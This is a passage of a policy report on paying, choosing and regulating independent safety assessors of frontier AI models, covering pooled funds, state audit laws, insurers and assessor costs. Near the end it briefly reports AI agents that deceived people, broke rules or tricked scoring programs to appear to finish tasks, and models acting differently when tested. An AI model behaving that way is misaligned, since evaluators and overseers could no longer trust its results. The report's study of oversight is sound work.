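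The medical rule also covers ties to competitors, which matter more in a pool because most of the money for assessing one developer comes from its rivals. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and now works as an assessor inside OpenAI. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds its stake, but a developer with a stake in an assessor could gain from a harsh report on its competitor.

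Developers that contribute to a pooled fund all benefit if assessments are cheap, quick and narrow. Rivalry may stop them from letting one developer get an easy report, but a board of developers could still agree on a small budget and modest tests for everyone. A majority of members from outside the industry would make that harder, particularly if they set the minimum scope of each assessment.

### Competition law

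Competitors that jointly finance and choose assessors may also break competition law. Developers might use meetings about the fund to share plans for unreleased models or agree on launch dates. If the fund buys most assessments, the companies behind it could hold down assessors' fees. They could also set entry terms that a smaller developer can't afford, then tell customers to avoid models without the fund's approval.

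Koivula and Tlaie argue that an independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would help address these concerns. It could collect confidential information from each developer without passing it to the others, and let any developer join on the same terms. This structure is best suited to preventing developers from exchanging secrets. A fund that sets one price for a whole industry's assessments may still attract attention from competition authorities, even if an independent board chooses the price.

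A levy that a legislature imposes carries less legal risk, because the companies are obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other. The law could also state which information developers may share with the fund. Without such a law, developers could ask competition authorities to review the plan before starting the fund.

### Who assigns the assessor

Random assignment prevents the developer, and any official who might want to favour it, from choosing the assessor. But it can also select an assessor with the wrong expertise. One that is good at finding software vulnerabilities may know nothing about how a model could help someone grow a virus. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues warn in guidelines that evaluation can require experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, Jefferson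 Public Radio reports.

An assigning body can group assessors by expertise before it draws lots. Suppose a developer needs a review of biological risks and five organisations are qualified. If one has a financial tie to the developer and another is too busy, the body draws from the remaining three. It can fill a team by holding a separate draw for each kind of expertise. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to use several organisations across the main areas of risk, each with deep technical knowledge, and separate draws would suit that approach.

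Choosing assessors by lot works less well when few have the necessary skills. If only one organisation can examine how a model behaves during training, it will be chosen every time. The developer can then predict who will assess its model, and the assessor knows it is hard to replace. That could make the assessor bolder, but it could also let it grow careless or charge too much.

A developer will sometimes have a good reason to refuse an assessor, such as the assessor's poor security or its recent hiring of someone from a competitor. The developer cannot easily use refusals to avoid scrutiny if it must give evidence and an outside panel decides. But if it can strike out one name without giving a reason, it will probably remove the most demanding candidate, which would be enough to change the likely outcome of a draw from three names.

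Frequent draws, like frequent rotation, would also waste the knowledge assessors gain. Koivula and Tlaie suggest rotating assessors that work with a single company after a set period. An assigning body could, for example, appoint an assessor for three years, which would give it time to learn, and then draw again without considering the developer's opinion of it.

Anthropic's idea of drawing only from highly rated assessors adds some protection against weak ones. The ratings could take into account how rigorously assessors reason in public, but an agency can judge that only if they publish enough of their reasoning, which depends on developers' confidentiality terms. The ratings would also influence who gets work, so an assessor that no longer needed to please developers might try to please the agency instead.

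### Who sets the fee and checks the work

Under Brundage's rule, the developer pays the assessor but doesn't choose it, which leaves open who sets the fee. If the developer negotiates the fee, it can insist on one too small for a serious investigation. If the assessor sets the fee, it can overcharge, because the developer can't go elsewhere. The body that appoints the assessor could avoid both problems by publishing rates for different kinds of work and allowing a larger fee when an assessor finds something that needs a closer look.

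A different risk with a fund that pays for everything is that, as a large buyer, it can push prices too low. FERF reports that companies which held a competitive review of their auditors reduced their fees by 25–30%, even when they did not switch firms. Some of that may be a useful saving. But auditors in the Gujarat experiment were paid enough to do the measurements properly, and a fund that always took the lowest bid could lose that benefit.

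Koivula and Tlaie would admit only assessors with a record of testing models for dangerous behaviour and with good internal security. Assessors would have to use approved methods, which the fund would update as the technology changed. A second person would check important work (the "four-eyes principle"). Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

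Such rules can show whether an organisation is competent, but not whether a particular report is right. To check reports, a fund would need to pay someone to repeat some of the work. If it redid a fifth of its assessments at full cost, a $105 million budget would cover $87.5 million of first assessments and $17.5 million of checks. The fund might prefer not to learn that an assessor it appointed had done badly, so the checkers should report to someone else, such as a regulator, and publish their results.

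### One fund with too much power

A single fund that collected the money, appointed the assessors and set their fees would have more power over them than any developer has now. An assessor that lost the fund's approval might have no other customers. If the fund's managers decided that a risk was exaggerated, research on it could stop throughout the industry. Before Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight, AFP reported.

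Government control would replace the developers' influence with political influence. The accounting support fee shows how quickly public priorities can change the Board's budget, even if the companies that pay the fee make no threats. The SEC approved a fee of $374.9 million for 2025. For 2026, under a new chairman, Paul Atkins, it cut the fee by 18.4% and the Board's budget by 9.4%. Atkins said the fee functions as a tax and called for fiscal discipline.

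The Federation of American Scientists' plan has a related weakness. It calls for private auditors to do the technical work, partly because it argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But a federal clearinghouse would accredit those auditors and assign their jobs, so an administration that wanted milder reports could pressure the clearinghouse without pressuring the auditors directly.

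Splitting up the tasks would limit the damage any one body could do. One organisation could collect the money under a fixed formula, another could draw assessors by lot under published rules, and a third could check a sample of the work. Publishing each draw, with the names of the eligible assessors and the reasons for excluding others, would let outsiders notice if critics were repeatedly left off the list. This arrangement would add administration and slow decisions, which is a disadvantage when a developer expects to release a model within weeks.

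Assessors would also be safer if the fund were not their only source of money. Donors could keep supporting organisations that the fund rejects, and state institutes could run their own tests. If developers had to give access to some of these organisations as well as to the assessor assigned by the fund, someone would be more likely to notice a mistake or a biased appointment.

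## Legal duties, insurers and customers as sources of demand

A pooled fund can pay assessors and choose them fairly, but a developer can still refuse to take part. Refusal can become costly if legislators set fines for unassessed developers, insurers decline to cover them or large customers decline to buy from them.

A legal duty to be audited every year also gives assessors a predictable income. If a law covers six developers and each audit costs $2 million, the developers must together spend $12 million a year, even in years when they see little benefit in an audit. An assessor can then hire permanent staff with less risk than if developers bought assessments mainly after a scandal.

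But the duty fixes only the number of audits. If each developer still picks its own auditor, the duty may increase what an auditor loses by writing an honest, critical report. In the earlier example of repeat contracts, a critical report reduced the chance of renewal from 90% to 60% and cost the auditor an expected $900,000. Without a legal duty, those chances might be 60% and 40%, and the same formula would give a loss of $150,000. The loss is larger with the duty because a developer that must hire an auditor every year is a much more valuable client. These probabilities are invented, and a critical auditor's chance of renewal would be higher if the developer had few other qualified auditors to choose from.

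### Illinois requires an audit

Legislators in California and New York considered compulsory audits in 2025 and dropped them. California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but an amendment on 2 September 2025 removed the requirement, according to *AI Audits*, a memo comparing the bills. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the removal of a similar requirement from New York's RAISE Act to months of negotiation with heavy industry influence.

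Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers.

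The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that earned, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The developer chooses and may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term would cover a business partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture. The bill also doesn't limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one developer, and a developer can change auditors without explaining why.

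The auditor gets better access than under many voluntary agreements. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it can make the auditor read them on site and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material failure to comply, the methods used and any conflicts of interest among the people who did the work.

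The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer decides what to redact, for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and must describe and justify the redactions. The state's Attorney General also sees only a redacted copy. An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, would have given the Attorney General the full report. The Senate's version therefore made it harder for the state to notice if a developer had removed too much.

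The audit is also limited to checking whether a developer followed its own plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the developer uses outsiders to assess those risks, but the developer sets its own danger thresholds, so it could pass by making weak commitments and meeting them. The audit therefore creates more work for compliance auditors than for organisations that test models, although the auditor must have experience working with frontier safety specialists.

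A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an audit costs $2 million, skipping the first one would cost less than complying. Public embarrassment would probably deter a large developer more than the penalty would.

### California has regulated the assessors first

California has written rules for AI auditors but does not yet require developers to hire them. SB 813, one of two laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations can charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", but payment cannot depend on the result. They must also be independent of those companies in their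 operations and management.

The law expressly does not require developers to hire an auditing organisation, but it gives them a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its AI, a court can take into account that an audit met a recognised standard, though the audit doesn't settle the case. Each auditing organisation must report yearly on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it does not have to publish its findings about clients.

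Developers will influence the criteria, because the agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what an assessor can realistically check, but their employers would benefit from criteria that are easy to satisfy.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before selling or conducting audits of compliance with California's AI laws. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from taking jobs where a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count. Someone who worked for a developer cannot audit the matters they were responsible for until 12 months have passed.

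Legislators weakened one of the bill's rules on people moving between auditors and developers. Earlier versions barred an auditor from accepting a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars an individual from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while working on the audit. An auditor could therefore write a lenient report and start job talks with the developer as soon as the audit ends.

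On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to speed up both laws and asked a group of experts to recommend further steps within two months. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the questions he put to them, including whether developers should have to embed a verification organisation in their offices.

In their 18 November report, the experts recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). This would create far more regular work than one compliance audit a year. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they also recommended licensing auditors and asked the state to consider assigning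 them to evaluations, so that developers would no longer hire their own.

Another recommendation is to add a surcharge to the fees that developers pay auditors and give the money to CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing service. A 10% surcharge would add $50,000 to a $500,000 audit and $400,000 to a $4 million one, which gives developers another reason to prefer the smaller audit. A charge based on a developer's revenue would not have this drawback.

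None of these recommendations is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session or act under his existing powers before then. Organisations that promote auditing have predictably welcomed the report, but overcoming the lobbying that removed audits from earlier bills will be harder. The Illinois audits start in 2028, so on the present timetable 2027 will mainly be a year of preparation, although Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that it would be "the year of the AI audit".

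### The European code, the federal bill and the White House accord

In Europe, the demand comes from a voluntary code of practice. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but has no general requirement to buy an outside audit. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. According to *AI Audits*, signatories report on each model to the AI Office and include the results of independent evaluations and security reviews, or explain why they have none.

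The code sets expectations for evaluators' qualifications, access and resources, and expects developers not to interfere with their work. It leaves developers to find and pay evaluators themselves. A developer that starts looking early and finds nobody qualified can go ahead without an evaluator, so a shortage of evaluators reduces the demand the code creates.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed by September 2025, and xAI had signed the safety and security chapter. Because the evaluations are tied to models rather than to a fixed schedule, a developer that releases models often should need assessors more often than it would under the Illinois law.

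In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would put testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Jay Obernolte supports the bill and that the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu called for a committee vote in September 2026. The bill had not become law by October, so it did not oblige anyone to buy an assessment. If Congress passed it, it might replace the Illinois audits, because the Illinois Senate's version lets developers comply through a federal law that the state has designated, provided that law's audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent.

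The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 leaves the arrangements to its six signatories. It may already have created some work for assessors, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its November agreements with them, but those agreements can lapse without anyone breaking a law.

| Measure | Who must be assessed, and how often | Who pays and who chooses | Independence | What becomes public |
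|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (Senate version) | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | The developer | No financial interest in each other; no contingent fee | Summary and redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The developer, if it wants an assessment | No dependence on the client; no contingent fee | Assessor's methods and funding changes, in reports to the state |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; it regulates audits required elsewhere | Left open | No impairing interest, self-review or job talks during the audit | Register of auditors |
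| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' riskiest models, model by model | The developer | Qualified evaluators; no interference | Model reports go to the AI Office |
| White House accord | Six signatories; no fixed schedule | Left open | "Independent", with no detailed test | Left open |

### Insurers

An insurer can require an assessment before it sells cover, as insurers of steam boilers once required inspections. Because the insurer pays for losses caused by faults the assessor misses, it has more reason than a developer to reject a lenient assessor.

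However, an insurer pays for damage only up to the policy's limit. Suppose a policy pays up to $50 million, and a thorough assessment reduces the yearly chance of a full claim from 2% to 1%. The insurer saves an expected $500,000 a year, so it would not want an assessment that cost more. If the accident would cause $1 billion of damage, Illinois's threshold for catastrophic property damage, the same assessment would be worth $10 million a year to society. An insurer therefore has little reason to demand deep investigation of disasters that far exceed its cover.

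The AI Underwriting Company, which helped to fund AVERI, is trying to build this market. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, co-founded the company. It publishes a standard called AIUC-1 for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. To get a certificate, a business hires an accredited auditor to check its controls, and specialists try to make the agent misbehave. An underwriter can then use the results to decide whether to offer cover and at what price.

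ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, announced in February 2026 that it had obtained insurance for its voice agents after certification against AIUC-1. These agents have particular uses, such as answering customers' calls. An insurer can estimate losses from a wrong refund or a leaked record much more easily than losses from a frontier model that helps someone build a weapon. Certificates for agents therefore show that insurance can create demand for testing, but they are little evidence of whether it will pay for frontier assessment.

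The insured business still pays for the audit and can choose among accredited auditors. The insurer can exclude lenient auditors, which the Illinois legislature has not yet done. The insurer has less incentive to exclude them if it earns a commission on each policy and passes the losses to another insurer, because it then gains from issuing more certificates and loses less when they prove wrong.

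Insurers can also respond to an unfamiliar risk by refusing to cover it. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Such exclusions may lead some companies to buy from specialist insurers that require assessments and leave others uninsured, particularly frontier developers rich enough to pay moderate claims themselves.

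### Customers

A business customer can refuse to buy a model until someone has assessed it. This already works for information security, where customers routinely ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report even though no general law requires one.

Frontier safety assessments could spread in the same way if enough buyers asked for them. If OpenAI's annual revenue is $40 billion, the lower of the estimates used earlier, customers who account for 1% of it spend $400 million a year. If they all threatened to leave, OpenAI would stand to lose more than the price of almost any assessment. But they might be thousands of businesses, each with little influence and good reason to let the others demand an assessment. A national government or a large bank can act alone, so public purchasing is a more promising place to start.

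Customers would also ask mainly about risks to themselves. A hospital wants to know whether a model gives bad medical advice or leaks patients' records, but it gains little from learning whether a stranger could use the model to attack a power station. Buyers already use Vals AI's scores to choose models, which is evidence that they value outside information about performance. There is much less evidence that they require a frontier safety assessment before buying.

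A legal duty can support private demand by creating documents that buyers and insurers trust. *AI Audits* argues that when such duties disappear, independent reports become harder to compare and insurers charge more for the uncertainty. A bank, for example, could compare two developers' safety more easily if their audits followed the same published standard than if each developer chose a different subject for its assessment.

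### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City tried to create an audit market with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. An employer cannot use an automated tool to help make hiring or promotion decisions in the city unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The employer or the tool's vendor pays for the audit and chooses the auditor.

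The law produced few public audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used an automated hiring tool, and an employer can decide that its tool has too little influence on decisions for the law to apply. Outsiders cannot check that judgment, so they cannot tell whether an employer that has published no audit is breaking the law.

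Enforcement was weak. The city department in charge relied largely on complaints and received only two in the law's first two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Penalties are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

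The quality of the audits is harder to judge. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people in the field for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it did not clearly define an independent auditor. Neither study measured whether employers deliberately chose lenient auditors. Many employers seem not to have published an audit.

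Illinois avoids part of this problem because it defines the covered companies by revenue and computing power, and there are few of them. A state official can easily notice if OpenAI has published no audit, but will find it much harder to notice that an auditor asked too few questions.

### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's audits of very large online platforms and search engines are a closer precedent. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois duty to them. Each platform must pay for an audit at least once a year, covering its duties under the Digital Services Act. Those duties include assessing how its service might spread illegal content or harm children.

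Platforms choose their own auditors but face stricter limits than Illinois developers would under the Senate's version. An auditor must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the audit's result. The auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform must publish the report, with any confidential parts removed, and explain how it will respond to the recommendations.

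Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms, including Deloitte, EY and KPMG, did much of the work, so the audit requirement quickly gave established firms a new business. Some auditors gave negative conclusions on particular duties, even though the platforms paid them and could replace them.

These firms had other clients to protect, and the European Commission could investigate the same platforms and fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For an AI developer with revenue of $65 billion, 6% would be $3.9 billion, compared with at most $3 million per violation in Illinois. A platform gains much less from a lenient audit if it expects the regulator to conduct its own investigation.

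The system was weaker on standards. The law requires "reasonable" and "effective" measures against broad social risks, but auditors had no established tests for many of them. In several reports, they relied on the platform's own definitions of vague terms. Such a report can be accurate about whether the platform did what it set out to do without establishing whether that was enough. This is also the main weakness of the Illinois audit.

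### Whether the gentlest assessor would win the work

Compulsory audits could bring in buyers who want a certificate and don't care how good the audit is. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both of California's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing only for show. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology said organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to meet a legal requirement, and that assessors may then find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

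Rif Saurous of the assessor METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers keep working with them. METR does not take fees from developers. An auditor that did would also have to consider the income it could lose.

Licensing addresses a weakness in DeAngelo's argument about reputation, which is that a scandal may bring an auditor more business if clients prefer lenient auditors. A regulator can take away all of an auditor's legally required work by revoking its licence, whatever clients prefer. The Californian experts want the state to be able to revoke the licences of auditors that lose their independence or technical skill. But Gujarat also certified its pollution auditors, and their readings were still badly wrong until someone other than their clients assigned them, paid them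 adequately and checked their work.

Licensing therefore needs to be backed by inspection. In the earlier example, an auditor had a 50% chance of losing a client after an honest report and a 10% chance of exposure after a soft one, so honesty was more profitable only if the auditor had more than five other clients. If inspectors raised the chance of exposure to 30%, two other clients would be enough. This makes inspection particularly valuable in a field with so few clients. AB 1405 lets the California agency investigate complaints but does not require routine inspections. The auditor and the developer are the most likely to know about a soft audit, and neither has much reason to complain. The auditor's employees might, and the law protects them if they do.

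When only a few assessors are qualified, a regulator may hesitate to remove a careless one because developers could be left unable to meet their own legal duty. It might prefer to give a private warning. Temporary supervision or a ban on new clients would punish the assessor without immediately closing it down.

Liability would let people harmed by a careless audit claim compensation from the auditor. The penalties in the Illinois Senate's version fall only on developers, and SB 813 covers how a court may use an audit in a case about an AI system, not the auditor's own liability. Greater liability would make a large audit firm more careful because it has a lot to lose, but it would have less effect on a small one. An assessor with $10 million in assets cannot pay more than that, whether the damage is $20 million or $1 billion. The prospect of ruin may also keep good specialists out of the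 field. Compulsory insurance for auditors would make more money available to victims and give another insurer a reason to check the auditor's methods.

Minimum standards stop developers from buying less thorough assessments. If every audit must include private interviews with staff and tests of a model without safeguards, an auditor can't win a contract by leaving them out. The Californian experts want the state to set such standards. But a buyer who needs only a certificate may treat the minimum as the most it should pay for. An earlier version of SB 813 also recognised assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That would have let a careful developer show customers and insurers that it had done more than the law required, but legislators left it out of the final law.

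Published reports would help outsiders compare auditors, but current laws make only some of the necessary information public. Under AB 1405, an auditor must tell its client what it did not assess and where its access fell short, but nobody has to publish this. In Illinois, the public will see a redacted report that includes the auditor's methods. If legislators combined the two requirements, a bank or an insurer could see whether an auditor regularly accepted narrower access than its competitors.

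These measures all make it riskier for an auditor to be lenient, but the developer can still look for a lenient one. If the state assigned auditors, the developer could no longer reward leniency with next year's contract. The Californian experts have only asked the state to consider this, and any bill that adopts it will have to pass a legislature that removed a much milder audit requirement in 2025.

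## What assessments cost and why few assessors can limit their depth

In November 2026, Massachusetts legislators were negotiating the final text of the Mass Wins Act, which would require much more assessment than the Illinois law. AI companies would need an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of their models' catastrophic risks about every four months. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reported that too few people have the skills to staff such a system.

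Higher pay could attract some of them. But an assessor also has to pay for tests, security and legal work before it examines any model, and it can spread those costs over only a few customers.

### What an assessor has to pay for

Staff are probably the largest expense for an assessor that can use models for free. Business Standard reported that METR advertised salaries of up to $503,000 in the summer of 2026. METR also matches retirement savings of up to 8% of salary and provides health insurance, so its most senior recruits cost more than that. A recruiter quoted in TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* puts pay for senior AI roles in general at $300,000 to $650,000. The earlier assumption of $500,000 per assessor is therefore plausible for a team of senior and junior people.

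At that rate, the staff for Apollo's work inside OpenAI would cost about $1 million. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six for four months, or two person-years. The total would be $600,000 at $300,000 per person-year and $1.6 million at $800,000. These figures leave out model use, managers' time and the earlier research that the team will rely on. Apollo had already tested OpenAI's methods for preventing models from covertly working against their developers, and had studied how models behave when they know someone is testing them.

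Staff also need more time per result as models learn to cheat. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes AI agents that routinely deceived people or broke rules to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Assessors therefore have to read the records of successful runs to check whether the model did the task or tricked the scoring program.

In March 2026, thieves stole METR's key for public models and used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks (METR, 2026), a rate of about $10 million a year. This is a rare indication of what model use is worth, although it measures the thieves' use and not METR's normal use. METR was slow to notice the theft partly because its own evaluations use so many tokens that heavy traffic and strange error messages seemed normal. Its usage dashboard also had gaps, and it received no bill because the developer had given it the credits for free. An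 assessor that paid for every token would have had a much better reason to monitor its use.

A test stops being informative once most models pass it or have seen its answers during training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* examined 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks in one part of METR's time-horizon test. Eleven had solutions available online, and another ten had public tasks. This gives METR a reason to write new tasks and keep them private, though it doesn't show that any model had memorised the answers. METR has also had to build longer tasks, because most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less and leading models could already complete many of them.

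Some new tests require expensive information. A client asked EquiStamp, a company that tests AI models, to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, one that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. For a test with 30 flaws, this information alone would cost $1.5 million to $3 million, and each flaw would lose its value once the software's maker fixed it. One frontier developer told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but it would mean testing the model on other people's systems.

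Assessors also pay people to do the same tasks as the models, because a model's score means little without a human result to compare it with. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a repeat of its trial of how AI tools affect programmers' speed, with about 40 programmers instead of 16. METR doesn't say what this costs, but human comparisons can quickly become expensive as tasks get longer. If an assessor pays three people $100 an hour each to attempt each of 50 tasks, the comparison costs $120,000 when each task takes eight hours and $3 million when each takes 200.

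AI agents can already complete some tasks that would take a person weeks. They have done so in MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR in which they recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. An assessor could save money by asking experts to estimate how long a task would take instead of paying them to do it, but the comparison would then depend on the experts' guesses.

Security costs depend little on how many models an assessor tests. METR (2026) reported in February that only the researchers on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's answers, and that they refer to the model by an animal codename. METR also makes a separate secret copy of its software for each evaluation, monitors logins, and has its security tested and audited at least once a year.

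The attackers who probed METR's systems in May 2026 used AI agents and tried to trick its staff into revealing their passwords. METR turned off nearly all its public services and its own access to sensitive data while it investigated, so it lost working time as well as money. It has since hired a head of security, bought more help from its security consultants, and planned to add a full-time engineer. Two such employees at $500,000 each would add about 6% to the payroll of an assessor with 35 other staff, but 20% for one with ten.

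### Lawyers and code reviewers in AVERI's pilot

AVERI's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite shows how legal and review work can cost more than computing. In the double-blind pilot, Google could not see AVERI's questions, and AVERI could not see the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Both sides first approved the code that would run. The encrypted questions and the model then went into a secure area of Google's cloud, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

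The protection added less than 5% to the computing needed, according to measurements by the chip maker Nvidia cited in the pilot's technical report. MINT Research reports that the expense came from the "human coordination required for legal agreements and code review". In a small 2024 trial of the same idea, the secure computation took just over a minute.

The engineering work required also limited what AVERI could check. To let AVERI inspect all of the model's software, Google would have had to rebuild it entirely from published components. That was too much work, so AVERI accepted that some private code would stay in place. The pilot used a small model that fits on a single chip. The project's next goal is to make the method work for larger models, which run on many chips.

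Later tests could be cheaper if they reuse the pilot's contracts and its tool for checking hidden code. The savings would be smaller if every developer insisted on its own contract and software, because lawyers and engineers would have to repeat much of the work for each new pair of organisations.

### Why the number of engagements matters

An assessor's yearly costs fall into two parts. It pays a fixed cost *F* for tests, security, software and core staff, however many assessments it does. Each engagement also has an extra cost *v*, such as the team's time and the contract. With *n* engagements a year, the average cost of each is

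*average cost = F/n + v*.

The table uses invented figures of $20 million for *F* and $1 million for *v*.

| Engagements a year | Share of fixed cost | Extra cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $1 million | $21 million |
| 5 | $4 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 10 | $2 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| 20 | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| 40 | $0.5 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |

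The first few clients reduce the cost per engagement the most. Going from five engagements to ten saves $2 million on each, while going from 20 to 40 saves only $500,000. An assessor that works for a handful of developers therefore has a high cost per engagement, and losing one client raises the cost of serving the others.

Having few clients also makes it hard for an assessor to recover its fixed cost. Once it has built its tests and hired its core staff, it is better off accepting any fee above $1 million than losing the engagement, and a developer that knows this can bargain hard. If five developers each paid $1.5 million, the assessor would receive $7.5 million against costs of $25 million. Donors, a government or a pooled fund would have to supply the other $17.5 million, or the assessor would have to spend less on its tests.

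Competition is expensive for the same reason. One assessor could do 20 engagements for $40 million. Four assessors with five engagements each would spend $100 million, because each would need its own tests, security and staff. The extra $60 million would buy some protection against a single organisation's mistakes, and a regulator could suspend one assessor without stopping all the work.

Sharing some equipment would reduce the cost of having several assessors. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. If $8 million of each assessor's fixed cost covered things that all four could buy once and share, the total would fall from $100 million to $76 million. Sharing software is fairly safe if outsiders can inspect it, but sharing tests is riskier because assessors that use the same questions will probably miss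 the same problems.

### Few buyers and few sellers

Interest in assessment is much wider than the market for it. Governments, companies and religious groups have asked METR for help understanding and testing AI, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. Most have no frontier model of their own to test, and few developers are large enough to need and afford repeated assessments at $5 million each.

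Those developers also tend to want the work at the same time. Between September and November 2025, METR reported evaluations of five models from three developers, along with reviews of risk assessments by Anthropic and OpenAI. If an assessor had two teams and each test took one team three weeks, 18 releases a year would fill a little over half of the teams' time. But if four releases fell within the same four weeks, testing them would take 12 weeks of team time, and the assessor would have only eight. It would have to cut each test to two weeks or turn developers away.

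A third team would cover the busy month, but the assessor would have to pay it all year. The team could build new tests in quiet periods if someone funded that work. Spreading assessments out would help more. Apollo argues that reviews of training can happen during training, without delaying a release. METR prefers periodic assessments of a whole company to assessments of one model at its launch, at least for the risk that models will act against their developers' wishes.

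Few people are qualified to do this work, which could make Massachusetts' proposed schedule hard to staff. "The AI universe is a very small one," Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin. If each four-monthly evaluation needed six people for the whole four months, as Apollo's pilot does, evaluating six developers would take 36 people working continuously. METR had about 35 staff in total in August. The law may not require such large evaluations, but it would also require the yearly audits.

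Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a federal bill that would have the government do some assessments while private organisations grow. The bill could help with timing but not with the shortage of specialists.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but that it couldn't find enough suitable people. She said this shortly before METR announced $71 million in new commitments. METR hired several strong researchers in the first half of 2026, but CNBC (2026) reported in October that it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field was "not robust enough right now".

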